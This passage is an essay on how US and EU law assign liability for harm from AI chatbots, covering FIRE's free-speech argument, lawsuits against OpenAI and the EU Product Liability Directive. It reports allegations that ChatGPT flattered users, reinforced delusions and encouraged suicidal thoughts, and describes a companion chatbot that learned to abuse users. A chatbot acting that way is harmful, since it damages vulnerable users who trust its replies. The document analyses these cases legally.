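*How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, by the American free-speech organisation FIRE, argues that a chatbot's outputs are expression, not products. FIRE relies on a case in which two people needed liver transplants after eating poisonous mushrooms that a guidebook had identified as edible. They sued the publisher, but a federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim, reasoning that a book's paper and binding may be a product but its ideas are not. FIRE fears that if developers must pay for harmful advice, they will stop chatbots from discussing whole subjects.

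This distinction is hard to apply to a system that learned its words from other people. When the companion chatbot insults somebody, the harm comes from the words, which are expression. But the company designed the nightly training on unfiltered messages that made such words likely. A mushroom guide's author writes each sentence, whereas the chatbot's makers affect its sentences only through design choices like this training. If courts excluded every harm caused by words from product law, it would cover hardly any of a chatbot's design.

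In California, a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child, and on 9 June 2026 the judge let the verdict stand. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, the judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on the platform". Meta expects higher courts to overturn the ruling. The ruling favours looking at design, but it may help less with chatbots than with apps that are hard to put down, because a chatbot that flatters or insults people does harm mainly through what it tells them.

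Other cases against chatbot makers so far consist mainly of allegations. In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve suits against OpenAI so that one court can handle them. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicidal thoughts, and that it had a "sycophantic design". In effect, they allege a specification failure, because they claim that the system did what OpenAI had optimised it to do. The court did not decide whether these claims are true when it grouped the cases.

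Another suit concerns a man who killed his mother and himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI failed to get the case dismissed, or paused while it dealt with a related one in a state court. The ruling was procedural, and the claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter and validate its users is still an allegation. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and their claims are also still allegations. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) write in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that the states accuse the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks.

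In three Florida suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI's defence comes close to the view that the fault lies outside the system. OpenAI argues that chatbots aren't liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT isn't a product in any case (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended claims too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

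### European law on products that keep learning

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, avoids part of the American dispute by stating that software is a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive doesn't divide defects into three kinds.

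Courts must consider several circumstances, including the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A company therefore can't escape liability just by showing that its chatbot learned harmful behaviour from its users.

Under the Restatement, whether a product is defective depends on its condition at the time of sale. If the companion chatbot was harmless when a customer bought it and became abusive a month later, an American claimant might have to argue that the way it learned was already a defect on the day of sale. Under the directive, the relevant time can extend until the product leaves the manufacturer's control, and a company that retrains a chatbot every night still controls it.

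The directive also limits how far a company can blame trolls. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's involvement does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person, although national law may let the manufacturer recover money from the third party. A manufacturer can generally defend itself by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence would hardly help the companion chatbot's company, since the abuse in its data was easy to find.

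As in American law, an ordinary insult isn't enough for a claim. The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use for work. Personal injury includes psychological harm only if it is medically recognised.

The philosophers' dispute about whether software can malfunction could affect product liability cases. Courts must presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows that an "obvious malfunction" during foreseeable use caused the damage, though the manufacturer may rebut this presumption. If a chatbot copies its users because its training rewards copying, the manufacturer could deny that it malfunctioned. The claimant could answer that anyone who bought a friendly companion would consider abuse from it a malfunction. If the court agreed with the manufacturer, the claimant could still try to prove in other ways that the chatbot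 was less safe than people were entitled to expect.

The dispute matters less for reporting under the EU's AI Act. The Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to harms such as death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Because the definition covers incidents as well as malfunctions, a company can't escape the definition by arguing that its system worked as designed.
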